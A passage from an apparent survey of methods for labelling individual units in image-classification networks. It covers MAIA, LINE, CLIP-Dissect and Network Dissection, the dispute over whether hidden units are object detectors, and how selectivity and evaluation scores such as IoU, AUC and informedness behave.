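If nearly every lamp in a collection stands on a bedside table, none of these methods can reliably tell a lamp unit from a table unit. An experiment can distinguish them, for example by showing the network a lamp in a forest. MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an agent that automates such experiments. It is built on a language model that also accepts images, originally a version of GPT-4. The agent writes short Python programs to test a hypothesis about a unit, then revises the hypothesis based on the results.

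According to a prompt in *AnyBottle* (2026), which still uses MAIA, these programs can fetch the unit's top images, generate pictures from text, edit existing pictures, and run any picture through the network to get the unit's activation and map. After at most 25 rounds, the agent has to give a description and a short label. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that can reuse results from earlier experiments and has a tool for describing active regions. With this flexibility, labelling one unit can take dozens of calls to a large model, plus the generated images.

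*LINE* replaces the agent's free choice of experiments with a fixed loop. It starts from a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names. Five are the classes whose photographs activate the unit most on average, and the other five are random. The loop then repeats four steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws the concept five times with varied camera angles and lighting.
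3. The network processes the five images.
4. The unit's average activation becomes the concept's score and goes on the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more concept to summarise the best three. The highest-scoring entry becomes the label. For one unit in a ResNet50 trained on scenes, the best starting names were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The model first proposed "flat surface" as their shared feature, which scored only 0.11. It then proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46, and no later proposal had a similar score. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66, so the unit's label was "weightlifting".

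The researchers compared LINE with three other methods on 100 units from each of six networks, mostly in late layers. One of these, Describe-and-Dissect (2025), captions crops of the top images and has a language model summarise the captions. The comparison used the benchmark from *CoSy* (2024), which generates images of each label and computes how often they activate the unit more than ordinary photographs do. The last row, from a separate test on photographs only, gives the correlation between a unit's activation and how well the label fits each image, as scored by a model similar to CLIP.

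| | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| AUC, ResNet50, scenes | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AUC, vision transformer | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| AUC, all six networks | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Correlation, all six networks | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.041 |

(A bug in the software for Describe-and-Dissect lowered its scores on transformers.)

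LINE has the highest AUC throughout, but the benchmark favours it because both use the same image generator and LINE picks the label whose generated images activate the unit most. With a different generator, its average AUC falls to 0.93, which is still ahead of the others. Much of the lead does not depend on the language model. Taking the best name from the initial scoreboard gives an AUC of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.045. The language model supplied the final label for only about a quarter of the units.

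The correlations are very low for every method. With a correlation of 0.047, a label accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in a unit's activation, so it is almost useless for predicting the unit's response to an ordinary photograph. The researchers nevertheless argue that LINE's labels fit the full range of activations, not only the highest ones.

LINE is also slow. It takes between six and nine minutes per unit and spends 88% of that time generating images. At the speed measured for the scene-trained ResNet50, labelling the 2,048 units of its last layer would take almost ten days.

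The loop tends to stay close to the first concept that scores well. After finding "weightlifting", it kept producing labels about bars and weights and never returned to pool tables, although the unit also responds to them. The results also depend on the starting names. LINE did poorly on a unit related to graduation clothing because none of the ImageNet classes on the scoreboard was related to such clothing. The loop sometimes invents labels, such as "longhorned vehicle" for a unit that CLIP-Dissect labelled "elk" and INVERT labelled "antelope". The invented label had the highest AUC of the three, at 0.95.

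### Which choices matter

The methods differ in which names they can give and which responses they use.

| Method | Possible names | Responses used | Part of the image | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | any list of words | top 100 images | whole | a word list |
| MILAN | free text | top 15 images | active regions | 60,000 descriptions, once |
| INVERT | labels of the collection | all images | whole | a label for every image |
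| MAIA | free text | images the agent chooses | whole, with a map | nothing |
| LINE | free text | generated images | whole | labelled images for the start |

CLIP-Dissect's labels improve with a longer word list. For the output units of ResNet-50, their similarity to the true class names rose from 0.42 with 3,000 words to 0.53 with 20,000. Free-text labels can also express relations, but they can be nonsensical, as "longhorned vehicle" shows.

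INVERT's correlation over the full range of responses is no better than CLIP-Dissect's, even though INVERT uses all images to choose the label, which might be expected to prevent labels that fit only the strongest responses. One label per unit may be too few. In LINE's experiments, INVERT's correlation doubled to 0.051 when it could combine up to three concepts.

The evidence on cropping is mixed. The same researchers blame crops for the vague labels of Describe-and-Dissect, such as "various perched creatures", because a fragment of an image is hard to caption. But *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses crops and gets good results. It takes the 20 images that activate a unit most, crops each to its most active region, and groups crops that look alike. It then uses CLIP to propose two names for each group, generates images of each name, and drops the names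 whose images fail to activate the unit. It also skips units whose strong activations differ little from their usual ones.

In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, 86% of the pictures generated from the names the method kept strongly activated the unit, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. A high score is expected, because the method had already removed names that failed this test. On output units, where the correct name is known, the method's labels were only slightly closer to it than CLIP-Dissect's (0.791 against 0.787). The improvement therefore seems to come more from rejecting bad names than from finding better ones.

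### Starting from a word

Someone who wants a lamp unit can also use CLIP-Dissect's scores, by comparing the units' scores for "lamp". The correction *p*(*t*) can be dropped because it is the same for every unit in the layer. In the invented case, the product for "lamp" is 0.12 for the first unit and 0.01 for the second, so the first is the lamp unit. With INVERT's approach, one would choose the unit with the highest AUC for "lamp". This requires sorting photographs into those with and without lamps, which is far less work than outlining every lamp.

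A keyword search of MILAN's descriptions returns an unranked list of units, which may be very long. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on pictures that often had the name of the object written in a corner. They then searched the descriptions of 1,024 units for "text", "word" or "letter", and 300 units matched.

LINE and MAIA study one unit at a time, so running either on a whole layer to find one lamp unit would be wasteful. It is quicker to generate a set of lamp pictures and record every unit's average activation on them in a single pass. The averages need a common scale before they can be compared, because a unit with large activations on all images would otherwise score highest for every word. One of CoSy's two scores provides this scale by subtracting the unit's average on ordinary photographs from its average on the generated pictures, then dividing by the standard deviation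 of its activations on the photographs.

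## Counting hits and false alarms on unselected images

Measuring how often a unit misses its object requires images chosen without regard to the unit's activation, and enough of them to include whatever the unit might confuse with the object. Gale and colleagues tested AlexNet this way in 2020 and concluded that convolutional networks trained to classify images "do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers", which contradicts much of the work described so far.

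They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through a pretrained AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then recorded the activations of 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. Dropping the misclassified photographs probably makes the units look like better detectors than they are, because AlexNet is more likely to misclassify a picture that barely activates the relevant units. It makes little difference for monarch butterflies, the main example, because AlexNet correctly classified 1,241 of the roughly 1,300 photographs in that class, compared with a little over half of all photographs. Since AlexNet is unusually good at monarchs, units for most other classes are likely to do worse.

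### Measures that disagree

Gale and colleagues compared several measures of how selective a unit is for one of the 1,000 classes. The strictest is localist selectivity, an all-or-nothing standard that none of the 5,210 units met. They also approximated Zhou and colleagues' 75% precision rule by taking the 60 images that activated each unit most and calculating the share from the most common class.

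Another measure, class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), compares averages. If *μ*_A is the unit's mean activation on images of class A and *μ*_¬A its mean on all other images, then

CCMAS = (*μ*_A − *μ*_¬A) / (*μ*_A + *μ*_¬A).

The class selectivity index is the difference between a unit's mean activation on its strongest class and its mean activation on all other classes, divided by the sum of the two means. A unit that averages 9 on lamps and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. Morcos and colleagues introduced the index in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) and warned that it does not fully capture the information a unit carries.

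Most units in fc6 and fc7 output zero for most images, so the second average is tiny and almost any preference gives a score near 1. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, an earlier version of the study, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) also computed the index for each unit's second-best class. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", while the most common class among its top images was "orangutan". A hypothetical unit that responds to only one image would score a perfect 1 for that image's class. Another that gives 0.9 for every image of one class and 0.8 for all others would separate the class perfectly but score only 0.06.

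Recall at perfect precision is a much stricter measure. It is the share of a class's images that activate a unit more strongly than any image from another class does. The highest value for any hidden unit was 8%, for unit 255 of fc7. That unit also responds to monarchs and has a precision of 97%, but at least one photograph of something else activates it more strongly than 92% of the monarch photographs do.

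This measure has the opposite fault, because a single photograph decides the score. With 720,000 candidates for the first intruder, one wrong label can greatly reduce the score, and adding more photographs of other things can lower the score but never raise it. In the 2019 version, even AlexNet's output units, which training pushes to respond to one class each, averaged only about 5%. The goldfinch unit, one of the best, scored 8.4%, although AlexNet had classified every photograph in the test correctly. AlexNet classifies a photograph as a goldfinch if the goldfinch unit is higher than the other output units on that photograph, even if the goldfinch unit is higher still on some photographs of other things. The goldfinch score rises to 95.2% after the final step, which turns the outputs into probabilities by comparing them with each other.

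Maximum informedness takes both kinds of error into account without letting one image decide. At a given threshold,

informedness = recall + specificity − 1 = recall − false-alarm rate,

where specificity is the share of images without the concept that stay below the threshold. Gale and colleagues computed it for every class and every threshold and kept the highest value. A unit that fires at random scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1, whatever the prevalence. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, recommends informedness for this reason, arguing that precision, recall and plain accuracy mislead anyone who doesn't know what chance would produce. It is also balanced accuracy on a different scale: doubling the balanced accuracy and subtracting 1 gives the informedness.

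Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, found the same kind of disagreement between measures when they applied four common tests for face selectivity to a VGG-16 trained on both faces and objects. When they treated each position on a map separately, an index built like CCMAS counted up to 20% of positions as selective for faces, and the other three tests at most 3%. When they reduced each map to one number, a different test counted the most, up to 35% of the maps. The choice of test made little difference to how well they could tell 100 people's faces apart using the same number of maps from each test.

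### The butterfly unit

Unit 1199 of fc6 (fc6.1199) shows why high precision among top images can mislead. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, a precision of 98%. Its CCMAS is 0.92, and it counts as a monarch detector under the 75% rule.

But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs. The rest are spread over the unit's whole range, from 0 to 95, with a mean of 39.2. The unit's activation is exactly zero on 72 of them, even though the examples of these that Gale and colleagues print are plainly monarchs.

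The CCMAS score implies that the unit's mean activation on other photographs is only about 1.6. The mean for monarchs is much higher, but there are 580 times as many other photographs as monarchs, so even a small share of them with high activations can outnumber the monarchs. Gale and colleagues therefore call the label "monarch detector" misleading. They think the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

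### Bus units chosen by Network Dissection

To check whether the problem was limited to AlexNet, the researchers took three newer networks and chose, in each, the unit that Network Dissection had labelled as a bus detector with the highest IoU. They then ran ImageNet photographs through the networks. ImageNet's three bus classes are school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses.

| Network | Training images | Buses among the top 60 | Mean activation on buses | Mean on other images | CCMAS |
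|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet | Places365 | 16 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 |
| VGG-16 | Places365 | 32 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 |

All three units respond more to buses on average, but none reaches a precision of 75%. The GoogLeNet unit trained on ImageNet is the most troubling, because it was the network's best match for "bus", yet something else activates it most strongly. Anyone who picked the unit by its IoU and took its highest values to mean "bus" would be badly misled.

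Despite its low score, the VGG-16 unit picks out buses far better than chance. About 0.3% of ImageNet photographs are labelled as buses, so 60 random ones would usually include none, but this unit's top 60 include 32. The test is also somewhat unfair to all three units. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a street scene labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm even if it contains a bus. The two networks trained on Places365 also learned from scenes, whereas most ImageNet photographs show a single main object.

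### What people saw in synthetic images

Gale and colleagues also tested the claim that synthetic images reveal object units. For each unit, they made 100 pictures, using a second network to keep them realistic. They recruited 333 volunteers and showed each unit's 100 pictures together to five or six of them. The volunteers said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. They had to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture.

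| | conv5 | fc6 | fc8 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| of these, share where the name fitted the class of the unit's top photograph | 34% | 23% | 95% |

Under 5% of the hidden units (11 of 256 in conv5) had pictures that people consistently saw as an object. Even for these units, the name people gave usually did not fit the photograph that activated the unit most. CCMAS did even worse, and in conv5 the class with the highest CCMAS never matched what people saw. For one unit, volunteers saw dogs and the top photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but the highest-scoring class was "monitor".

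Only 59% of the output units passed the test, although each of them certainly stands for a class. The test therefore misses about two in five units of the kind it is meant to find, so the 5% should not be read as the share of hidden units that respond to objects. Network Dissection had matched 49 of the 256 conv5 units in an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, or about 19%, with objects. Part of the gap between 5% and 19% comes from Network Dissection's low cutoff, and part from the difficulty of recognising anything in the synthetic pictures.

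### The figure of 99% false alarms

At the threshold with the highest informedness, Gale and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of over 99% for fc6.1199, whose informedness is 0.82. They also report a rate of over 99% for another monarch unit, number 3290, which has the highest informedness they found, 0.91. The lowest false-alarm rate they report for any unit is 96%.

Their methods section defines the false-alarm rate in the usual way, as the share of non-butterflies above the threshold. Under this definition, the reported figures are impossible, because informedness is recall minus the false-alarm rate, and a unit with a false-alarm rate of 99% could not score above 0.01. The results section instead uses the term for the share of above-threshold images that are not butterflies, which is 1 minus the precision. This explains the rate of 0.02 reported for fc6.1199 at the stricter threshold,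 which admits only the top 60 images, one of which is not a monarch.

Prevalence explains the gap between the two definitions. The study does not report separately the recall and false-alarm rate behind the 0.82, but a recall of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 11% would produce it. The table applies these illustrative rates to a test with equal numbers of monarchs and other images, and to the collection that Gale and colleagues used.

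| | Balanced test | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 1,000 | 1,241 |
| of these, above the threshold | 930 | 1,154 |
| Other images | 1,000 | 720,295 |
| of these, above the threshold | 110 | 79,232 |
| Balanced accuracy | 91% | 91% |
| Precision | 89% | 1.4% |

At the same threshold, the unit's precision is about 90% in the first column but just over 1% in the second. It would reach 50% in a collection where about one photograph in nine showed a monarch.

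"Over 99%" is slightly too high even as a statement about precision. Unit fc6.1199 gives zero activation for 72 monarchs, so its recall cannot exceed 94.2% at any threshold above zero. With an informedness of 0.82, its false-alarm rate in the usual sense is then at most 12.2%, or about 88,000 images. Non-monarchs therefore make up at most 98.7% of the images above the threshold. The same reasoning gives at most 98.1% for unit 3290. "Over 99%" would be right for fc6.1199 if the threshold were zero, so that any activation counted as a response. About 17% of all photographs activate the unit, and just over 99% of those are not monarchs, but the informedness at that threshold is only about 0.77.

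The correction is small and does not change the practical point. Someone searching this collection with fc6.1199 at its "best" threshold would have to look through about 70 photographs to find each monarch. But that threshold is best only in the sense that it balances two rates, and anyone looking for monarchs would set it higher.

It is not clear whether any threshold would give fc6.1199 more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Such a threshold would need at least 621 monarchs above it and fewer other images than monarchs. That allows a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% if exactly half the monarchs are above it. The two thresholds reported for this unit are too far apart to show whether this is possible, since one has 60 images above it and the other has tens of thousands. Reporting precision at 50% recall would be more useful than reporting results at either threshold.

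### What the false alarms might be

A false alarm in this test is any image with a different class label that activates the unit, which penalizes units that detect something broader than a class. ImageNet has about 120 dog breeds. Suppose a unit is active on every dog and on nothing else, and is scored as a detector of flat-coated retrievers. Its recall is 100%, its false-alarm rate is 12% because of the other breeds, and its informedness is 0.88. If all classes are the same size, its precision is under 1%.

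These numbers look much like those of fc6.1199, so we can't use the counts alone to distinguish a noisy monarch unit from a clean unit for something broader. The broader category might be orange and black patterns, or small bright things against leaves. Other butterflies can't explain the roughly 79,000 false alarms in the illustration, because ImageNet has only five more classes of them, with about 6,500 photographs in total. Sorting a few hundred of the false alarms by hand would help decide between these possibilities, and anyone who plans to use a unit should do this anyway.

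It also means the study provides little evidence about whether units detect parts, materials or general categories. A unit that found every wheel or every patch of snow would get poor scores for all 1,000 classes. The conclusion that hidden units do not detect objects is well supported only for categories as narrow as an ImageNet class.

### The airplane unit

The best evidence on the other side concerns the airplane unit in the VGG-16 from the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues. The unit's IoU was only 9.0%. The network's training data had no airplane label. Five of its 365 scene classes relate to aviation, such as "hangar" and "runway", but photographs of these places don't always contain an airplane.

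The researchers then tried the unit on ImageNet, whose images and classes were not part of the network's training. ImageNet has two classes of airplane, "airliner" and "warplane". They counted an image as an airplane if the highest value on the unit's map was above 23.4. The balanced accuracy was 85.6%.

This is impressive for a single unit that nobody trained for this task, tested on a kind of photograph the network had not seen. The monarch units had an easier test, because AlexNet had been trained to label monarchs on the same photographs that Gale and colleagues used.

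On the scale that Gale and colleagues use, 85.6% is an informedness of 0.71. The airplane unit is somewhat weaker than fc6.1199, at 0.82, and clearly weaker than unit 3290, at 0.91. Yet Gale and colleagues present the monarch units as failures, while the other study presents the airplane unit as a success.

Much of the contrast between the studies comes from how many other images each plotted alongside images of the object. Bau and colleagues report balanced accuracy and plot the unit's activations for 1,000 airplanes and 1,000 other images. If the unit had a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, which would fit the reported accuracy, its precision on the plotted images would be 90%. Across all of ImageNet, where two classes in a thousand are airplanes, its precision would be under 2%. Gale and colleagues plot their 1,241 monarchs among more than 700,000 other images, so the overlap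 looks overwhelming even if only a few per cent of the other images overlap with the monarchs.

### Which score to use for a rare object

Balanced accuracy can hide large differences in precision when the object is rare. If two candidate units both have a recall of 90% for monarchs, but false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 1%, their balanced accuracies are nearly equal, at 94.95% and 94.5%. On the ImageNet photographs, their precisions would be 61% and 13%.

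*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 scores for this kind of blindness. One test takes a concept that fits a unit and deletes half of the concept's labels at random. This worsens the fit, because half of what the unit responds to no longer counts as the concept, so a sound score should fall. For a unit that had matched the concept perfectly, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but if the concept was present in 0.2% of the images, balanced accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.95%.

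They repeated the test on real units from image and language networks and counted how often each score fell by more than a thousandth of its range. IoU fell by that much for 94% of units, correlation for 99%, and balanced accuracy, as calculated here, for 64%. (They call this version "inverse" balanced accuracy because it treats the unit's activity as the truth and the concept as the prediction. For the same reason, their "recall" is what most people would call precision.) AUC, the ranking score used by INVERT, fell by that much for only 53%, which fits INVERT's tendency to choose labels that are too narrow.

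Oikarinen and colleagues trace most such failures to rare concepts. They recommend correlation, IoU or the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). These scores change with the concept's prevalence, so they describe a unit on one collection only. They are still acceptable for picking a unit if the test images resemble those it will be used on. Reporting recall and the false-alarm rate as well lets other people work out the precision for their own images.

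### The word and the facts

Much of the dispute is about the word "detector", and both sides have changed their standards over time. Martin (2021), one of Gale's co-authors, points out in his doctoral thesis, *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, that Zhou and colleagues first required a precision of 75% and later an IoU of 0.04. Bowers, who led the work on localist units and also co-authored the 2020 study, used cutoffs of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 on the same scale in three papers. Martin adds that in neuroscience a detector is a single cell that represents a significant event and triggers a response. He does not think Zhou and colleagues meant that, but he objects that the word still overstates what their units do. He prefers to drop the cutoffs and treat selectivity as a matter of degree, and he considers maximum informedness the most reliable of the four measures he compared.

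Bowers and colleagues had found units that met the strict standard in small recurrent networks trained to recall lists of words. Each of these units responded more to every word with a particular letter than to any word without it. Gale and colleagues suggest that such networks need these units to keep several words in memory without blending them, whereas an image network identifies one picture at a time. Martin's later experiments count against this explanation, because raising the risk of blending did not produce more highly selective units. Gale and colleagues also mention that the recurrent networks were very small, which may instead explain why they had such units.

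The two sides' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. The results for the airplane unit are compatible with the low recall of fc6.1199 among its top images, and with the finding that no hidden unit separates a class perfectly. An informedness of 0.82 or 0.91 means that the monarch units carry a great deal of information about monarchs, which readers would not easily guess from the statement that the network has no object detectors.

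That information is still not enough for some uses. A unit with a recall of 93% would need a false-alarm rate below 0.16% to find monarchs among 700,000 photographs of other things with a precision above 50%. That rate is about 70 times lower than the 11% in the illustration.

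## Checking that the label is right and repeatable

The score used to pick a unit's label, such as "lamp", may be just as high for a wrong label, or a different set of images might have led to a different label. Both problems are easy to miss. Recent work studies them in a general form that covers most labelling methods.

### One form for many scores

Oikarinen and colleagues fitted the tests from 19 studies into one framework. Let *a*ᵢ be the unit's activation on image *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it does not. A score *s*(*a*, *c*) measures how well the two lists of numbers match. Labelling a unit then means searching a list of concepts for

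*ĉ* = arg max *s*(*a*, *c*).

Some scores use a binary activation *b*ᵢ, which is 1 if *a*ᵢ is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. For Network Dissection, *i* stands for a pixel instead of an image.

| Score | *s*(*a*, *c*) |
|---|---|
| IoU | Σ*b*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / (Σ*b*ᵢ + Σ*c*ᵢ − Σ*b*ᵢ*c*ᵢ) |
| F1 | 2Σ*b*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / (Σ*b*ᵢ + Σ*c*ᵢ) |
| AUC | share of pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher *a*, counting ties as half |
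| Mean difference | average *a* where *c* = 1, minus average *a* where *c* = 0 |
| Correlation | average of (*a*ᵢ − mean of *a*)(*c*ᵢ − mean of *c*), divided by both standard deviations |

Whether a method scores labels by IoU or F1, the ranking is always the same, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). For example, an IoU of 0.04 is equivalent to an F1 of 0.077.

### Removing true labels and adding false ones

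A good score should be highest for the correct concept and lower for any narrower or broader one. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
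| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision is perfect for "animal" as well as "pet", and recall is perfect for "dog" and "cat" too. Only IoU singles out "pet".

On real collections, the test that deletes half of a concept's true labels simulates a label that is too narrow. A second test simulates a label that is too broad by adding false labels to random images until the concept has twice as many labels. The table shows the share of units whose score fell noticeably in each test, averaged over eight sets of units from image and language networks.

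| Score | True labels removed | False labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Mean difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| Plain accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Adding labels can never lower precision, since every active image that showed the concept before still does. This is a problem for any study that asks people only whether a label fits the top images, because that question measures only precision.

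The rarer a concept is, the less AUC drops when the label is too narrow. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for 100 pet photographs in a collection of 100,000 and 0 for the rest, and that 50 of the 100 show dogs. Each dog photograph ranks above the 99,900 photographs without pets and ties with the 50 photographs of other pets. The AUC for "dog" is (99,900 + 25) / 99,950 = 0.99975, almost the same as the AUC of 1 for "pet", while the IoU for "dog" is only 0.5. If half of all the photographs showed pets and half of those showed dogs, the AUC for "dog" would drop to 0.83. Most concepts are rare in a large collection, so AUC is often high even when a label is too narrow.

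Random changes might not resemble real mistakes, so the researchers also replaced each class with the next broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. When they did this for the output units of a vision transformer, IoU fell for 99.8% of units and precision fell for none, much as in the random test.

Nobody knows the correct label for a middle-layer unit, so the researchers used the concept with the highest IoU, which made IoU almost certain to do well on those units. Units with known concepts, mostly output units, provide stronger evidence. The researchers scored every pair of unit and concept with each measure, then checked how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones, on a scale from about 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Correlation reached 0.88, IoU and F1 0.81, AUC 0.76, the mean difference 0.70 and precision 0.67. Correlation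 probably does best because it uses the activations themselves and needs no threshold.

Cosine similarity, which is correlation without subtracting the means, came a close second at 0.87 and also passed both tests. But its score for one set of units fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when the researchers added 1 to every activation of those units. The next layer could cancel this constant, so adding it has no effect on what the network can do.

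The choice of test images also affects the score. A common shortcut is to take half of them from the unit's strongest responses and half at random. With this mixture, adding false labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of units. Over-sampling the top images makes any score behave more like precision unless one corrects for the sampling.

People use such shortcuts because judging every image is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a way to estimate how well a label fits all images at lower cost. The method shows raters the most informative images more often and corrects for the uneven sampling, which cuts the cost by a factor of about 30. A statistical method for combining several people's ratings reduces the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

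### How many images a score needs

Even a sound score is only an estimate from the images tested. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2025), Yan, Oikarinen and Weng work out how far this estimate can be from the score over all images of the same kind.

The guarantee assumes that the list of concepts is finite and that the images are independent random draws from the population of interest. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the measured score of every concept on the list is within some margin *r* of its true score. The chosen concept's true score is therefore at most 2*r* below that of the best concept on the list, because the chosen concept's measured score may be up to *r* too high and the best concept's up to *r* too low.

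For IoU with a list of *K* concepts, the margin is

*r* = √( ln(2*K*/*δ*) / 2*m* ),

where *m* is the number of images that activate the unit or show the concept. Images that do neither don't affect IoU, so they don't help to estimate it.

Suppose a unit is active on 250 of 50,000 photographs, and a concept appears in 100, 50 of which activate the unit. Then *m* is 300 and the IoU is 0.17. With Broden's 1,197 concepts and 95% confidence, *r* is 0.13. If *m* is similar for the other concepts, the chosen label could be 0.27 worse than the best one, which is more than its measured score. Reducing *r* to 0.01 would take about 54,000 images that activate the unit or show the concept. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors are usually smaller, but the guarantee is too loose to be useful for the low scores typical of middle-layer units.

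The margin for AUC also grows as the concept becomes rarer. In simulations with a concept present in 0.1% of images, AUC and recall had much larger errors than IoU and precision. Plain accuracy had the smallest errors, but it is a bad choice because it can be high even when the unit and the concept are unrelated. If a unit is active on 0.5% of images and an unrelated concept appears in 0.1%, they agree on about 99.4% of images because most images have neither.

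The guarantee also does not show that a label is right in the everyday sense. If the correct label is "lampshade" but the list does not include it, the method can return "lamp" and still fully satisfy the guarantee.

### Repeating the labelling on resampled images

A unit's label can also change with the images used to assign it. When Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 using between 100 and 50,000 photographs, one unit's label varied among "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another's among "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles".

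To measure this instability without collecting more images, they use the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique:

1. Draw images at random from the collection until the new set is as large as the original. Each image goes back after it is drawn, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Label the unit again using the new set.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each label wins.
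4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a set of candidates until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

If "lamp" won 70 runs, "lampshade" 18, "candle" 8 and "vase" 4, the set would contain the first three, so reporting the unit simply as a lamp unit would be a mistake.

The next table compares the two labelling methods on three networks, including ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022. The set sizes are for 90% of runs instead of 95%.

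| | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect: runs won by the top label | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect: labels in the set | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |
| Network Dissection: runs won by the top label | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Network Dissection: labels in the set | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |

Network Dissection is more stable on the first two networks, perhaps because it uses the position of the response. But on ConvNeXt, its most frequent label appears in barely more than a quarter of the runs, so the label from a single run is unreliable. Repeating the labelling takes little extra computation because the network processes each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 repetitions added about 30% to the running time.

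Yan and colleagues also give a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept. If the right concept is missing from the set, at least 95 of the 100 runs must have returned a different one. That many errors are very unlikely when each run is likely to be right, which requires the right concept to be on the list and to have a true score clearly above every other concept's.

The proof also assumes that the runs are independent, which is hard to justify because they all reuse the same original images. If they were independent, 95 errors in 100 runs would be practically impossible, even with a 50% chance of error in each. The bootstrap is good at exposing unstable labels, but a stable label may still be wrong. For example, if nearly every lamp in the collection stands on a bedside table, resampling will reproduce that flaw, and a lamp unit may be labeled "table" in all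 100 runs.

### Making new pictures of the concept

Generated images can show things that the original collection lacks. *CoSy*, the 2024 benchmark on which LINE did well, usually generates 50 images for each label, from a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" a lamp. It then uses AUC and a standardised mean difference to compare the unit's responses to these images with its responses to ordinary photographs.

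Kopf, Bommer and colleagues checked their test by applying it to 50 output units in each of four networks. The true class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and randomly chosen names had average AUCs of 0.44 to 0.49. The test therefore rejects labels that have nothing to do with the unit. Random names are easy to reject, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether the test can distinguish similar labels such as "lamp" and "candle".

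This test is particularly poor at catching labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures of pugs will activate it as strongly as pictures of mixed breeds, so "pug" and "dog" will both score close to 1. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the test effectively has missing labels, because it counts every ordinary photograph as lacking the concept, even those that show it. AUC and the mean difference hardly change when labels are missing, so they are usable here, but for the same reason they cannot penalise "pug". One remedy the researchers suggest is to measure recall on generated pictures and precision on real photographs, and combine the two into F1.

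Ji and colleagues test labels in a similar way, but use a threshold. Their activation rate is the share of generated pictures that activate a unit more than 99% of ordinary photographs do:

activation rate = (number of generated pictures with *a* > *T*) / (number of generated pictures),

where *T* is the unit's 99th percentile. One ResNet-18 unit had two proposed labels, both based on its top images. Pictures of "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 98%, and pictures of "small round beards" 26%, so the second label is probably wrong. It is not unrelated to the unit, however, since ordinary photographs exceed the threshold only 1% of the time.

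The average of 86% for ResNet-50 covers only the labels that the method kept. The method discards every label whose activation rate is below the average for all proposed labels, even if that average is high. Without this step, the average was 73%, which is fairer to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 58%. That comparison still favors the method, because it skips units whose 99th-percentile activation is less than ten times their median activation.

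The checking step seems to improve the labels. On output units, where the correct names are known, it raised the similarity between the labels and those names from 0.766 to 0.791.

### Errors from the image generator

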